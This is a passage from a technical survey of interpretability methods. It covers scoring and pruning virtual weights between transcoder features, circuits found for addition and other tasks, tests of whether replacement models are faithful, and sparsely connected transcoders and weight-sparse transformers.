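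Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of text because a weight can help on some tokens and hurt on others. When Turner and colleagues plotted the average effect of individual weights over batches of 16,384 tokens, the batch averages typically spread widely on both sides of zero, even for weights that were clearly helpful overall. They used a billion tokens for each weight they sampled.

### Weights that act inside the model

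A weight into a feature reaches the output through that feature. If the weight changes the feature's activation by Δf, and v lists how much one unit of activation adds to each logit, the weight adds vΔf to the logits. Its effectiveness is then

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta f)^2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(v)\big]$$

For Δf, Turner and colleagues correct for suppression as before, by comparing the feature's actual activation with its activation without the weight. A weight that keeps a feature off is therefore scored for its effect on the output.

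In the earlier example, Δf was −5 for the suppressing source. If each unit of the target's activation adds 0.1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.01, the source's effect on the output is about 0.0012 nats.

Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the variance, which sums $p_k(1-p_k)v_k^2$ over the output tokens and ignores how the logits move together. It agreed less well with helpfulness. A feature that raises all 4,096 logits by the same amount has no effect on the output. The full variance is correctly zero for this feature, but the simpler sum is positive.

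Weights into attention scores are harder still to score, because the attention from one token must sum to one. If a head's attention to some token is 0.2 and a weight adds 1 to that token's attention score, removing the weight lowers the attention to about 0.08 and raises the attention to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had. How much this changes the output depends on how different the first token's contribution is from the head's average output, so the output stays the same if every token contributes the same thing.

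The formula for the attention-score weights treats repeated uses of a weight in one context as independent, assumes that no feature switches on or off, and ignores correlations between features. These weights are the largest family, so nearly a third of all the effectiveness scores are rougher approximations than the rest.

### What the rankings bring to the top

For "IN", ranking by effectiveness drops "utions" and puts "T" first and "E" second. The top few outputs are all upper-case and pronounceable after "IN", and the order largely matches the ranking by helpfulness.

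The raw weights from "IN" are roughly normally distributed, and the median is about a third of the largest. Effectiveness spans about ten orders of magnitude, and its median is one ten-thousandth of the maximum. But the distribution of effectiveness has no gap, so any cutoff between "effective" and "ineffective" weights has to be chosen.

Raw weights are less misleading for some features. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights go to the East Asian full stop and to byte tokens that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights go to pieces of Latin-script text such as " European" and " fran". These weights are also quite helpful, and re-sorting them by effectiveness changes little. A researcher who looked only at this feature could reasonably conclude that raw virtual weights are reliable.

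A feature for word endings in European languages, mainly French, is a harder case. Its largest raw weights go to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down, but the top of the new list still mixes harmful weights with helpful ones because, by definition, a weight has to be effective to do much harm.

Effectiveness helps most in understanding the circuit of the line-break feature. The feature's 50 highest activations all occur in repeated blocks of declarations in code, yet the weight from the line-break token is among the weak positive ones, far below the misleading weights from positions. The effectiveness ranking puts the line-break token near the top, together with the negative weights from other whitespace tokens. These negative weights account for much of the feature's selectivity, and a score that ignored inactive targets would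 have missed much of their effect.

To see whether the pattern holds beyond a few chosen features, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from the six families, sampling more heavily at both ends of the effectiveness ranking. The least effective weights necessarily had helpfulness close to zero. Weights in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those at the top were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Only some families showed a similar gap in raw size.

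One would expect this from training, because gradient descent corrects weights that greatly increase the loss but does little to correct harmful weights that barely change the output. Effectiveness therefore identifies helpful weights well at the very top of the list but poorly in the middle.

### Pruning the least effective weights

The point of finding interference weights is to remove them and read what is left. Turner and colleagues removed weights from the least effective upward and measured the loss on held-out text:

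| Share removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

The trained model improves on a uniform guess by 4.94 nats. Removing 70% of the weights loses about 0.2% of that improvement, and removing 85% loses about 1.4%. But removing 85% still leaves 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. With only 1% left, which is close to the original parameter count, the model performs much worse.

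Ranking weights by effectiveness works far better than ranking them by raw size, except for negative weights from features to logits. One possible reason is the error in the second-order estimate. A strongly suppressed token has a probability close to zero, so the estimate is tiny, even though the token could become quite probable without the suppression.

Effectiveness is closely related to older methods for shrinking neural networks, which also rank weights by a second-order estimate of the damage from removing them. Those methods remove a network's own parameters, but a virtual weight is a product of several matrices, and no edit to the original parameters would delete one virtual weight and leave the others unchanged. The pruned model is therefore useful for interpreting the original model, but not for running it with less compute.

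To test whether ranking by helpfulness would allow much deeper pruning, Turner and colleagues measured a random sample of 7,765 weights, since measuring every weight was impractical. Average helpfulness was positive for 47.6% of the sampled weights, and 12.7% had no effect. Tens of percent still counted as helpful when only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero were included. If that share held across the whole model, it would have tens of millions of helpful weights.

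This count probably overstates how dense the model is. If about 48% of the weights are helpful and 13% do nothing, about 40% are harmful. Among weights with any effect, the split between helpful and harmful is roughly 55 to 45, close to the even split that random signs would produce. With a billion tokens, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant, so the confidence intervals don't rule out an overcount.

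In the sample, the helpful effects add up to about 13 times as much as the harmful ones, and they are concentrated in a small share of the weights. Keeping the most helpful 2.43% of all weights would preserve 90% of the total positive helpfulness, which Turner and colleagues call helpfulness mass. Preserving 99% of it would take 13.6% of the weights. In the whole model, these shares are about 8 million and 45 million weights.

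The 2.43% figure is based on only about 190 sampled weights. A sample of 7,765 from 331 million will also miss nearly all of the rarest and most helpful weights. If those weights make up much of the total, the true density for 90% is lower than the estimate. The figures also add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing millions together could do much more damage, or less.

### The basis or the score

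Turner and colleagues conclude that better scores won't make this model sparse. They reason that helpfulness is the most direct measure available for a single weight, and it still leaves tens of percent of the weights in place. Pruning by effectiveness already reaches about the same density before the loss increases, so a better score would improve little on it. They suspect the problem is the basis, the set of units between which they compute the weights.

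The number of weights needed to express a rule can depend on the basis. As a simplified example, suppose 2,000 tokens end words, another 2,000 begin them, and the model has learned that a word beginning follows a word ending. With tokens as the units, this rule takes 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million weights, all of them helpful. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 4,000 weights to connect the tokens to these units and one weight between the units. Scoring the 4 million weights would not reveal this shorter description, because none of them is interference that could be filtered out.

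Turner and colleagues suggest that languages and parts of speech might work as units in this way. They add that several of their transcoder's features respond to unrelated things, and that the four attention heads probably do too. They propose using the scores to test for a better basis, which should let researchers discard the vast majority of weights as ineffective or harmful. Even then, someone would have to work out how the remaining weights compete through the softmax.

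The argument about the basis is plausible, but the numbers don't rule out a better score. The argument relies on the count of helpful weights, which includes many with almost no effect. Just 2.43% of the weights might account for most of the total helpfulness. That is well below the 15% density at which pruning by effectiveness already raises the loss by 0.07 nats. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call it intriguing. At about 2% density, the expanded model would have only about twice as many weights as the original has parameters, which might be worthwhile if the weights were easy to interpret.

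Testing it directly would take a very large amount of compute. The exact formula for helpfulness covers only the three families that lead to logits. The other three contain about 210 million weights, each of which would have to be ablated separately. At a billion tokens per weight, this would take about two billion times as many tokens as the model was trained on.

Both scores would be harder to compute in deeper models. In a one-layer model, a feature writes directly to the logits, so its effect v is a fixed vector. In a model with many layers, the effect also passes through later heads and features, and changes with the prompt. The number of weights also grows roughly with the square of the dictionary size. ERA and TWERA therefore remain the practical substitutes at scale. Another option is to train models or dictionaries to have few connections from the start.

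### A learned ordering

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) object in *Matryoshka Attribution* that testing weights one at a time ignores how their effects combine. Their method learns a ranking by removing many weights at once. They tested it on the toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, whose matrix A of target connections is known.

Every virtual weight i gets a score $S_i$, which starts at zero. At each training step, the method draws a random budget k, the number of weights to keep, and multiplies each weight by

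$$\alpha_i = \sigma(S_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The method then computes the loss of the partly masked model and adjusts the scores by gradient descent.

With three weights whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives multipliers of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every multiplier rises with the budget and the order stays the same, so each larger selection contains the smaller ones. Because the budget k changes at every training step, the scores have to work at all levels of sparsity, and one training run produces a complete ranking.

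In principle, joint masking could also handle pairs of accidental weights that cancel each other, which give misleading results when weights are tested one at a time. It can rank both weights near the bottom because removing them together has no effect.

Arora and colleagues changed the toy model only by freezing the matrix that compresses the features and training just the matrix that reads them out, because this reproduced the earlier results reliably. They then trained two versions of their method, with different optimizers, for 3,000 steps. They compared both versions with raw weight size, ERA, TWERA, co-activation frequency and Expected Gradients, which averages gradients of the loss at random points between a fully masked model and an intact one.

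The two learned rankings and Expected Gradients did far better than the four older scores. All three came close to the best possible result when Arora and colleagues judged weights by the effect of removing each one alone. Of the three, a gradient-averaging method was best at recovering the connections in A. The learned ranking trained with Adam, a standard optimizer, was best when they kept the top k weights, set the rest to zero and measured the loss.

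The two tests differ in the same way as the two definitions of interference. Recovering A means finding the connections the task requires, while the loss test is about finding those that lower this trained model's loss. On the loss test, the best ranking reached a lower loss than the full toy model, which means it placed harmful weights at the bottom. The comparison somewhat favors the new methods, because they use the loss to compute their scores and the four older ones don't. Still, the older scores' poor results in this toy model were clearly due to the scores themselves, not the basis.

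Even so, the argument about the basis in the one-layer transformer may still hold. The toy model has few real connections by design, so a good ranking can isolate them, but the connections among the transformer's tokens and features may not be sparse. Learning a ranking for the transformer would require 331 million scores, about the number of parameters in a small modern language model. This is feasible and would show how much of the remaining density comes from scoring weights one at a time. A dictionary of 10 million features would require tens of trillions of scores.

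## What each method shows about circuits that hold across inputs

Researchers can avoid scoring tens of trillions of weights by studying one narrow task. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for a single sum, then examined the virtual weights among all the features that are active on such sums. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could run all of them and record which ones activate each feature. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets all of these sums right, and the 18-layer research model gets 98.6% right.

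### One sum: 36+59

The prompt is "calc: 36+59=", with the prefix included because the 18-layer model does much better with it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph, three paths lead from the two numbers to the answer. One uses only the final digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 drive a feature for that pair of digits, which drives features for sums ending in 5. The other two paths estimate the size of the sum, one roughly and one more precisely. The paths combine near the output, where an estimate of about 92 and a final digit of 5 give 95.

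The features for pairs, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", work like entries in a lookup table. The model needs an intermediate step of this kind because no feature can detect a sum directly from features for the two numbers. Suppose a feature's pre-activation h consists of a contribution from the first number, a contribution from the second and a constant. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

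because both sides contain the same contributions. If the feature is active on 1+4 and on 2+3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature is then also active on 1+3 or 2+4, which means it can't be a feature for "the sum is 5". The argument applies to any numbers, as long as the attention pattern doesn't change with them.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues inhibited groups of features by setting them to the negative of their usual activation. Inhibiting the final-digit features of either number weakened the rest of the final-digit path and left the size estimates mostly intact. Inhibiting the rough-size features had the opposite effect. When they inhibited the "ends in 6" features, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the final digit of 9+9. When they inhibited the "ends in 9" features instead, the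 model answered 91, not the 92 that 6+6 would suggest. The experiments support the separation between the paths much better than they support any exact account of how the digits combine.

### All 10,000 sums

A graph for 36+59 contains only the features that are active on that prompt. Five pairs of final digits produce a sum ending in 5 (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8), and this prompt includes only 6 and 9.

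For the general circuit, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that are active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts and computed the virtual weights among them. Their interactive display for the 18-layer model contains 2,931 features. Most of the connections made sense given the sums that activate the two connected features. For example, features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from features for 7+8 and for 6+9. The lookup features also promote the matching final digits directly, and the rough-size features promote every answer in the right range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers. The models seem to add by combining many partial rules. The virtual weights show how those rules connect for sums that nobody has traced individually.

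The virtual weights leave out the step that brings the two numbers in 36+59 together, because information about 36 has to reach the "=" through attention. They also don't show how much each partial rule contributed to a particular answer, which the attribution graph does. The interventions were on this sum, so there is less causal evidence for connections it doesn't use.

Knowing exactly when each feature is active also made the labels more reliable. When Ameisen and colleagues labeled features from ordinary text, they mistook a 6+9 lookup feature for one that represents sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the examples. Such a mistake would make a correct connection look wrong or redundant.

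Restricting the domain removes a lot of interference mainly because it leaves so few features. If the 2,931 features come from the dictionary of 10 million, the number of possible connections falls from about 47 trillion to about 4 million. By the earlier estimate for random directions, a target in the full dictionary would have roughly 300 unrelated features whose overlap with it is more than four standard deviations above zero. Among 2,931 features, we would expect 0.1. The largest accidental overlap would be only about 30% smaller, but far fewer accidental weights would be mixed in with the real ones.

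This filter has the advantage over TWERA that it keeps negative weights between features that exclude each other, because two features can both pass it without ever being active together. For the same reason, it can't remove all interference. A feature for 6+9 and a feature for sums ending in 4 should never be active on the same sum, yet both pass, so an accidental positive weight between them would stay in the list. In arithmetic, a reader would notice that such a connection makes no sense, but in most other domains it would be much harder to tell.

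### Circuits read from weights in other domains

Harmful requests can't all be listed the way two-digit sums can, but the companion paper by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, still includes a weight-based result about refusals. As Ameisen and colleagues describe it, the features for harmful requests in general receive their global inputs from features for various specific categories of harm. A graph for one prompt would normally show only the categories that the prompt involves, so the weights give a broader view of the circuit, as they do for addition.

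The result for refusal is less precise than the one for addition. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that labels like "harmful request" lump together features that play different roles at different depths. They struggled to label features correctly even in arithmetic, where every answer is known, and suggest the problem is worse for refusal features, which come in dozens of gradations. They also found global connections mostly rather difficult to understand.

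Dunefsky and colleagues had already combined fixed weights with a narrow domain in 2024. They used a task from earlier research on GPT2-small, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. By analyzing one prompt, they identified features in layer 10 that received their input from earlier features through a single attention head in layer 9. They then ran all 100 prompts of this form, one for each year of the century, and selected the layer-10 features whose activations varied most.

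For those features, they computed the fixed weights from layer-0 features through that one head. Many of the strongest weights came from features that respond to two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The layer-10 features' effects also made sense, since each feature responded most to years in a certain range and promoted the years that follow them.

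They also checked how few features the task needs by keeping the k most variable features in layer 10, setting the rest to zero and measuring performance. They then did the same with neurons. With fewer than 24 units, features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, possibly because it promoted all years about equally. Removing it helped, though even the full transcoder didn't match the original model. A feature can evidently vary a lot across a set of prompts without being useful on them, which is a weakness of choosing features by their activity.

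Dunefsky and colleagues also tried to work out what a feature responds to without looking at any text that activates it. They could use any fixed weights and trace circuits on prompts whose words were hidden from them. For one feature in layer 8, the circuit led back to earlier features, whose fixed weights to tokens suggested a surname, a year, an opening bracket and a semicolon. They guessed that the layer 8 feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and the texts that activate it most confirmed this. The prompt-specific circuit narrowed down which earlier features to examine, and the weights showed what those features respond to.

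WeightLens, from *Circuit Insights*, uses weights on a much larger scale to try to describe every feature in a dictionary. It works from the first layer to the last, so each feature can inherit candidate tokens from earlier features that connect to it with unusually large weights.

*Circuit Insights* compared WeightLens descriptions with ones written by a language model from activating texts, using about 250 features per layer. A language model judged both. The WeightLens descriptions generally scored higher on clarity, which measures whether text written from the description activates the feature, but lower on purity, which measures whether the feature is active only on what the description covers. So the tokens in a WeightLens description usually activate the feature, but other things often activate it too.

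Weights alone were least informative in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B has only about six active features per token, but most of its features depend heavily on context and few received a validated description. In layer 21, one feature responds to insects that live on plants, especially larvae, yet one of its strongest weights comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages. WeightLens could discard that connection only by running the model. When WeightLens failed to describe a feature, the descriptions written from activating texts were also poor, so part of the difficulty lies in the features themselves.

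*Circuit Insights* also compared weights with an attribution graph for the later of the two Gemma-2-2B features that respond to "all". On the prompt "The team completed all", two strong upstream connections in the graph were also among the feature's outlying weights. The graph's largest contribution, 8.91, came from the token "all", although the feature's largest direct token weights belong to unrelated tokens like "Penh". The rankings differ because the graph includes only sources present in the prompt, and "Penh" isn't one of them.

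### From one graph to many prompts

The other way to find a general circuit is to build graphs for many prompts and look for what they share. One difficulty is that a model can use different features to do the same thing on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become less general as the dictionary grew.

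When a dictionary splits concepts into several features, a connection that holds across prompts can look rare in a count of recurring edges. Suppose two concepts are each split into ten features, and each prompt activates two features from each concept at random. Even if the first concept drives the second on every prompt, each of the 100 possible edges will appear in only 4% of the graphs. The split also complicates virtual weights, because it spreads what a person would call one connection over 100 of them.

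Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by grouping similar features into "supernodes". They do it by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. This is slow, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the work. The right groups can also depend on the prompt. In the acronym example, three features for different forms of the word "digital" belong together because only the word's first letter matters there. On a prompt about the meaning of the word, the differences between them might matter.

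Conversely, one feature can become active through different circuits. CircuitLens, the second method in *Circuit Insights*, takes 100 texts that activate a feature and records which earlier features and attention heads contributed strongly in each. It drops contributors that appear in too few texts, then groups the texts by how many contributors they share. In Gemma-2-2B, layer-0 features averaged 1.05 groups each and layer-7 features 4.5. Tracing a typical layer-7 feature on one prompt would therefore miss most of the ways it becomes active.

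These averages depend on the settings. For a feature that responds to color words, one setting put descriptions of clothing and containers into a single group. A stricter setting separated white clothes from green or black containers and left the remaining texts ungrouped. *Circuit Insights* also tests the pooled circuits only indirectly, by rating the feature descriptions a language model writes from them, and a good description doesn't show that the groups correspond to separate mechanisms.

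Hanna and Ameisen built a graph for every example in their planning datasets and used a fixed rule to pick out planning features. A feature counted if it was active on the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had the word in five of its ten top-activating texts. Different features, such as those for "accountant" and "biologist", could therefore belong to the same category, so no single feature had to recur across examples.

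When a Qwen-3 model correctly chose "an", a larger share of the influence between input and output tended to pass through planning features than when it got "an" wrong. For "a", the more common article, the difference was weaker and in the opposite direction. The share was never large, probably because much of the influence passes through features that promote an article without favoring either one.

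The interventions also covered whole datasets. Turning up the planning features helped a lot on "an" examples but made hardly any difference on "a" examples. Turning up randomly chosen features didn't help, so the improvement probably depended on which features were turned up. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, which often fail on "an", had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded. A single graph could not have shown that pattern. The method requires researchers to know the planned word in advance, and it worked less well on a similar task with the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

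Pooled results can also depend on how researchers prune each graph. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) builds a circuit for each prompt by keeping the 4,096 most influential features and then the smallest subgraph with 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence. Because these cutoffs are relative, a feature with the same influence on two prompts may be kept on one and pruned on the other, depending on what else is active. The number of circuits that include a feature would then depend partly on how influential the other nodes are.

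*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) compares the shapes of graphs instead of their individual features. It builds one graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural patterns that separate sound steps from faulty ones. This avoids the "during" problem, but the paper acknowledges that its method doesn't observe the underlying circuits directly. A pattern that predicts errors may not identify the connections that cause them.

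### When the answer depends on where the model attends

Using more prompts doesn't help when the important step is choosing where to attend, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. Residual-direct weights show even less than the graph in that example, because the first "Sally" and the prediction are on different tokens. Fixed weights through a head could show that the head copies names, but not what determines which name it attends to.

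Earlier research explained this behavior in small attention-only models. The head attends to "Sally" because the word before it is "Aunt", which matches the current word. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backward in this case.

Their multiple-choice example is harder to explain by guessing. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces its answer, "B", to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)" and directly to the token "B". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. They then found three features that appear to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They hypothesize that the features attract attention to the correct option, but stress that this involves a lot of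 conjecture and that the model might instead link the letter to the year in some other way.

Fixed weights exist for this step too, but they belong to pairs of features. Ignoring normalization, constants and reconstruction errors, the part of a head's attention score that comes from features is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s,t} a_s\,a_t\,\big(d_s^{\top} W^h_{QK}\, d_t\big)$$

The index s runs over the features that have written to the current token's residual stream, t runs over the features of the token that the head might attend to, and the matrix combines the head's query and key weights. For cross-layer features, d is the sum of the decoder vectors written before the head. The term in parentheses is the same on every prompt, so one could use it to check whether a "correct answer" feature attracts attention from a feature that marks the place for an answer.

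The number of feature pairs is the main obstacle. With 235 active features per token, each head has up to 55,000 feature pairs for one pair of tokens. The relevant behavior may also be spread over several heads, so that it isn't visible in any single head's weights. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training dictionaries on attention layers, or replacing those layers, to get units that are easier to interpret.

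### Whether either method describes the original model

Attribution graphs and virtual weights both describe a model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. Determining whether the original model computes its answers in the same way requires separate evidence, and the usual steering experiments provide less of it than they seem to.

Suppose that an attribution graph has an edge of 3.2 from feature A to feature B, and researchers test it by freezing attention and setting A's activation to zero. B's pre-activation has to fall by 3.2 (apart from normalization), almost regardless of what the original MLPs do, because the test repeats the multiplications that produced the edge. The residual stream changes by A's decoder vectors multiplied by the change in A's activation, and B's pre-activation is the dot product of the stream with B's encoder vector. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct edges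 are nearly certain to pass such a test, and guaranteed to pass if the intervention continues up to the layer that B reads from.

The effects after B are the informative ones, because the original model's own MLPs have to carry them to C and the output. In the addition example, a change in the answer from 95 to 98 after inhibiting "ends in 6" is good evidence that the features matter, but a weaker lookup feature is poor evidence for the circuit.

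Other choices make these experiments easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb several features at once, try several ranges of layers, and use the range with the largest effect. They often have to push features to negative values to change the output meaningfully. In the acronym example, setting the "say _A" feature to the negative of its normal activation had only a minor effect on the answer, but setting it to minus five times that activation had a visible one. They think that a feature often captures only part of a mechanism, which would explain why such strong interventions are needed. Because the interventions are so strong, their success doesn't show that the strengths in the graph are right.

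Ameisen and colleagues ran a better general test, because they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts instead of choosing promising ones. They held each ablation in place for three layers, starting with the feature's own, and measured the relative change in the activations of later features. The rank correlation between graph influence and these effects was 0.72, and few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the model, or the reverse. In a separate comparison, a feature's total influence predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edges did, and both predicted it better than its activation did. But influence has no sign in these tests, so they can't detect cases where a feature excites its target in the graph but inhibits it in the model.

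Agreement between the original model and the local replacement weakens over longer distances. Even one layer after a perturbation, the cosine similarity between their responses is only about 0.8. That similarity implies a normalized squared error of at least 0.36, even with the best rescaling. The measured error was about 0.4, so most of it comes from the direction of the response rather than its size. Over later layers, the directions drift apart gradually, and the sizes can become badly wrong, especially with large dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the errors in size, since the original model rescales the stream after a perturbation and the local replacement doesn't. Long chains in a graph are therefore less trustworthy than short ones.

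Virtual weights also have no error terms to account for what the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. The largest dictionaries left a reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even a transcoder with no error on its training text could compute a different function from the original model on unusual inputs. This matters particularly for virtual weights, because their main appeal is that they are the same on every input, but they may not describe the original model on unusual inputs.

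Approximation quality also varies between dictionaries. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders at preserving a model's predictions with few active features. Shi and colleagues note that transcoders did worse for six layers of Gemma 2 2B, according to the release of Gemma Scope, a set of open dictionaries. A result about virtual weights in one dictionary may therefore not hold for another.

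Researchers can test a weight-based circuit on the original model over a whole dataset, as *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) does for vision transformers, which classify images. It multiplies the virtual weights of a cross-layer transcoder by co-activation statistics to get a general circuit of concepts, such as one leading from fur texture to four-legged animals to dogs. The test replaces the ten most important concepts with their average activations and measures the drop in accuracy. It repeats this for concepts chosen by raw weights, by co-activation alone and at random. The evaluation of TWERA lacked the comparison with co-activation alone. However, the test only measures how well a method chooses concepts, so a method could do well while getting the connections between them wrong.

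Some features have a more direct link to the original model. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the same neuron's weights, also resemble their neurons in activation pattern and circuit connections. The more closely two of these features match their neurons, the closer the virtual weight between them is to a product of the model's own weights. Features without a matching neuron can't be compared this way, so the evidence for their connections has to come from perturbing the original model.

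## Training models and dictionaries to have fewer connections

Scoring and filtering both start from a table of virtual weights in which nearly every entry is nonzero. In the one-layer transformer, even a perfect filter might leave millions of weights to read. Some researchers try to avoid such a table by training dictionaries whose features have few connections, training language models whose own weights are mostly zero, or splitting an existing model's weights into new units.

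### Sparsely connected transcoders

Ordinary dictionary training rewards having few active features on each token, but not having few connections between features. Each feature therefore ends up slightly sensitive to a long tail of earlier ones, and these weak connections can add up to a large effect. Drori (2025), in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, gave every virtual weight a switch that is either on or off:

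$$\tilde a_t = \phi\Big(\sum_s M_{s\to t}\,V_{s\to t}\,\tilde a_s\Big), \qquad M_{s\to t}\in\{0,1\}$$

Here φ is the activation function and M is the switch. During training, a penalty on the switches pushes most of them to zero. After training, each switch has the same setting on every prompt, so two features are either always or never connected.

Training runs the dictionaries twice on each batch. In the ordinary run, they take the model's real activations as input, and in the masked run, each feature receives input only through its remaining connections. The loss rewards good reconstruction in both runs, and a further term keeps the masked run faithful to the ordinary one. Without the ordinary run, the masked dictionaries might learn to reconstruct the activations through computations that the original model doesn't use. The method also trains dictionaries on the attention outputs, so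 it covers connections that pass through attention heads. It still uses the attention patterns and normalization divisors from the original model, and every feature has an unmasked connection to the token embeddings.

In principle, this penalty handles suppression better than ERA or TWERA. A negative weight that keeps a feature off can remain, because removing it would switch the feature on and worsen the reconstruction. An accidental weight between features that wouldn't be active together even without it doesn't improve the reconstruction, so the penalty should remove it.

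Drori tested the method on Pythia-70M, a model with six layers, using 4,096 features per dictionary. Reconstruction improved as features kept more connections, but it leveled off at a worse value than ordinary dictionaries reach. Even with every switch on, the masked run leaves out the reconstruction errors, and errors in each layer carry over to the next. Many features never became active. The masked run had more of these dead features than the ordinary dictionaries did, but the ordinary dictionaries had many too, so sparse connections probably weren't the main cause.

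Drori examined a run with a median of about 100 connections per live feature. (Including inactive features would make connections look sparser than they are, as the benchmark *SCALAR* (2025) points out.) Some connections made sense. For example, a feature for biographies, especially passages about education, led back to features for words like "university" and "faculty". Other connections didn't make sense, such as the one from a feature for prefixes like "multi-" and "twin-" to a feature for phrases like "three apples". A feature for capitalized words after "of" had 169 connections, most of them from features for "of" in different contexts. Masking doesn't fix this, because the dictionary has split one useful direction into many.

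Researchers can read the connections from the switches without activation data, although they still need text to label the features. Drori doubted that these connections gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary, but had not compared the two. Getting clearly more insight might require fewer than 20 connections per feature.

Memory is also a problem, because there is one switch for every pair of features. Drori suggests using co-activation to choose about 1,000 candidate connections for each feature. For 10 million features, this would leave about 10 billion switches, but it would again miss connections through which one feature suppresses another.

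*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains each layer's transcoder to predict the sparse features of the next layer, starting at the output and moving backward. It lowers the limit on active features as training proceeds, but according to the paper, a feature dropped this way may still matter to the output.

A short list of connections could also be wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, warns that a transcoder can reproduce what a model computes while using a different mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows one way this happens in a toy model of logical functions, where cross-layer transcoders replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits. Drori's masked dictionaries include cross-layer transcoders, so they could have this error even if they stay close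 to the ordinary run.

### Weight-sparse transformers

If the language model itself is sparse, researchers can study it directly instead of replacing parts of it with a dictionary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained this way on Python code. After every training step, the researchers set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and lowered the number of nonzero entries over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero at many points in the model.

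Sparse weights can make virtual weights exactly zero. Most of the models have 2,048 residual channels (the dimensions of the residual stream), and the training procedure is designed to leave each neuron at least four nonzero weights. Suppose one neuron writes to four channels chosen at random, and a later neuron reads from four. The chance that they share a channel is about 0.8%. If they don't, their virtual weight is zero, whereas in a dense model it would almost always be a small or medium-sized number.

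To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask that keeps as few nodes as possible while holding the task loss at 0.15. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. Deleted nodes stay fixed at their average activation over the training data. The resulting circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as circuits pruned from dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting only the circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged performance on the task.

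The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first MLP produces one signal for any opening quotation mark and another for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have understood the circuit without task data.

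They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied by hand. In one, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, the components have 100 connections. In the other, which decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the main components have 283, and components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

The bracket circuit nevertheless gave the best evidence that these circuits hold across inputs. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head uses a high average to detect a nested list. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise it. Both changes caused the expected errors, and the long lists did so even without pruning.

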